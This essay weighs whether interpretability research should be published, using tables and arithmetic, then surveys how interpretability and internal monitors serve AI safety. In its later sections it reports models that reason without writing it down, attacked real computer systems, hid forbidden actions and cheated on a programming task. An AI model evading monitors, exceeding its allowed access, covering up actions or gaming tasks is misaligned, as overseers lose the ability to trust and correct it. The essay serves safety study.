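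They expect interpretability to become more useful for safety and capabilities together, as do some of the commenters under their post. They also think a few publishing decisions will account for most of the effect. A researcher who has published five minor findings without causing harm therefore shouldn't assume that a major one will be equally harmless.

*Interpretability externalities case study* goes further and concludes that most good interpretability research should stay unpublished, even though the papers on H3 and its successor would probably not make advanced AI arrive much sooner. It suggests learning from the military, which has long needed to share research among scientists while keeping it from the public.

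Secrecy slows safety research too. According to a reply quoted under Hobbhahn and Chan's post, people underestimate this effect when they picture interpretability as a search for one big insight. Much of it is software, which improves when thousands of users complain, fix small faults and add features. The NIH's agreements with DuPont also suggest that openness helps research, since easier access to engineered mice brought in more researchers and led to more varied work.

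This means that s > a isn't enough to justify publishing. It shows that publishing is better than not doing the research, but sharing the finding privately may be better still. The table compares the options in months for two imaginary findings.

| Finding | Shared privately: s − a | Published: s − a |
|---|---|---|
| An insight into attention | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Software for inspecting models | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 8 − 4 = 4 |

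Publication passes the test for both the software and the insight, but it is the better choice only for the software. The right comparison is between the extra months that publication gives to safety and those it gives to capabilities. Publishing the insight adds two months to safety and three and a half to capabilities.

Some people expect a published finding to be used mostly for capabilities, partly because engineers greatly outnumber safety researchers. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued instead that because so few people work on interpretability, each paper helps that field far more than it helps the much larger field of capabilities.

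Each side may be right about a different kind of finding. Imagine 500 safety researchers and 50,000 engineers. If a finding makes everyone 1% more productive, both fields gain about four days' worth of progress a year, regardless of their size. But suppose the finding has a valuable use that is hard to spot, and each reader has a one in 100,000 chance of spotting it. The chance that at least one engineer spots it is 39%, compared with 0.5% for the safety researchers. The size of the audience is therefore more of a reason for caution with deep, general insights than with routine results.

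Stephen Casper, one of the researchers whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected, pointed out that many techniques for making networks easier to interpret also make them perform worse. For those techniques, a is close to zero and publishing is an easy decision. He also thought that work too risky to publish often shouldn't be done at all. Work shared in private circles can leak, and a commenter who favoured such circles admitted having no better model than keeping work inside a single research group. Even that doesn't keep safety work separate from capabilities work if the group belongs to a company that builds leading models, as Anthropic's interpretability team does.

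### What interpretability is doing for safety now

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that that team's main aim used to be a full account of the mechanisms inside neural networks, but over the past year it has moved towards work it expects to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change by the end of 2025. It now checks its methods on "proxy tasks", which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a later safety goal. These tests showed that sparse autoencoders, the kind of network in Gemma Scope, are good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour, but simpler tools do better when researchers already know what they are looking for.

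Part of Anthropic's reason is that older ways of monitoring models may be becoming less effective. Developers can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

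Lindsey thinks the worry about unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal values directly. The team has also put a lot of work into investigating recent incidents. This is stronger evidence than a citation or a favourable survey answer, because a developer is using interpretability to examine real misbehaviour, but it doesn't establish the size of s. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits remain unclear.

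Anthropic could measure the benefit of monitors that inspect a model's internal values by planting misbehaviour in test runs and comparing the share caught with and without those monitors, at the same rate of false alarms. If the share rose from 80% to 85%, the company would have to estimate when monitors that read only the model's outputs would have reached 85% in order to express the gain in months. Those monitors might never reach 85% if written reasoning keeps getting less informative, and the safety gain would then have no equivalent in months.

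Anthropic would also need to examine the effect on capabilities. Investigating why a model cheated on a programming task may help engineers catch future cheating, but it may also help them train a model that can do the task properly.
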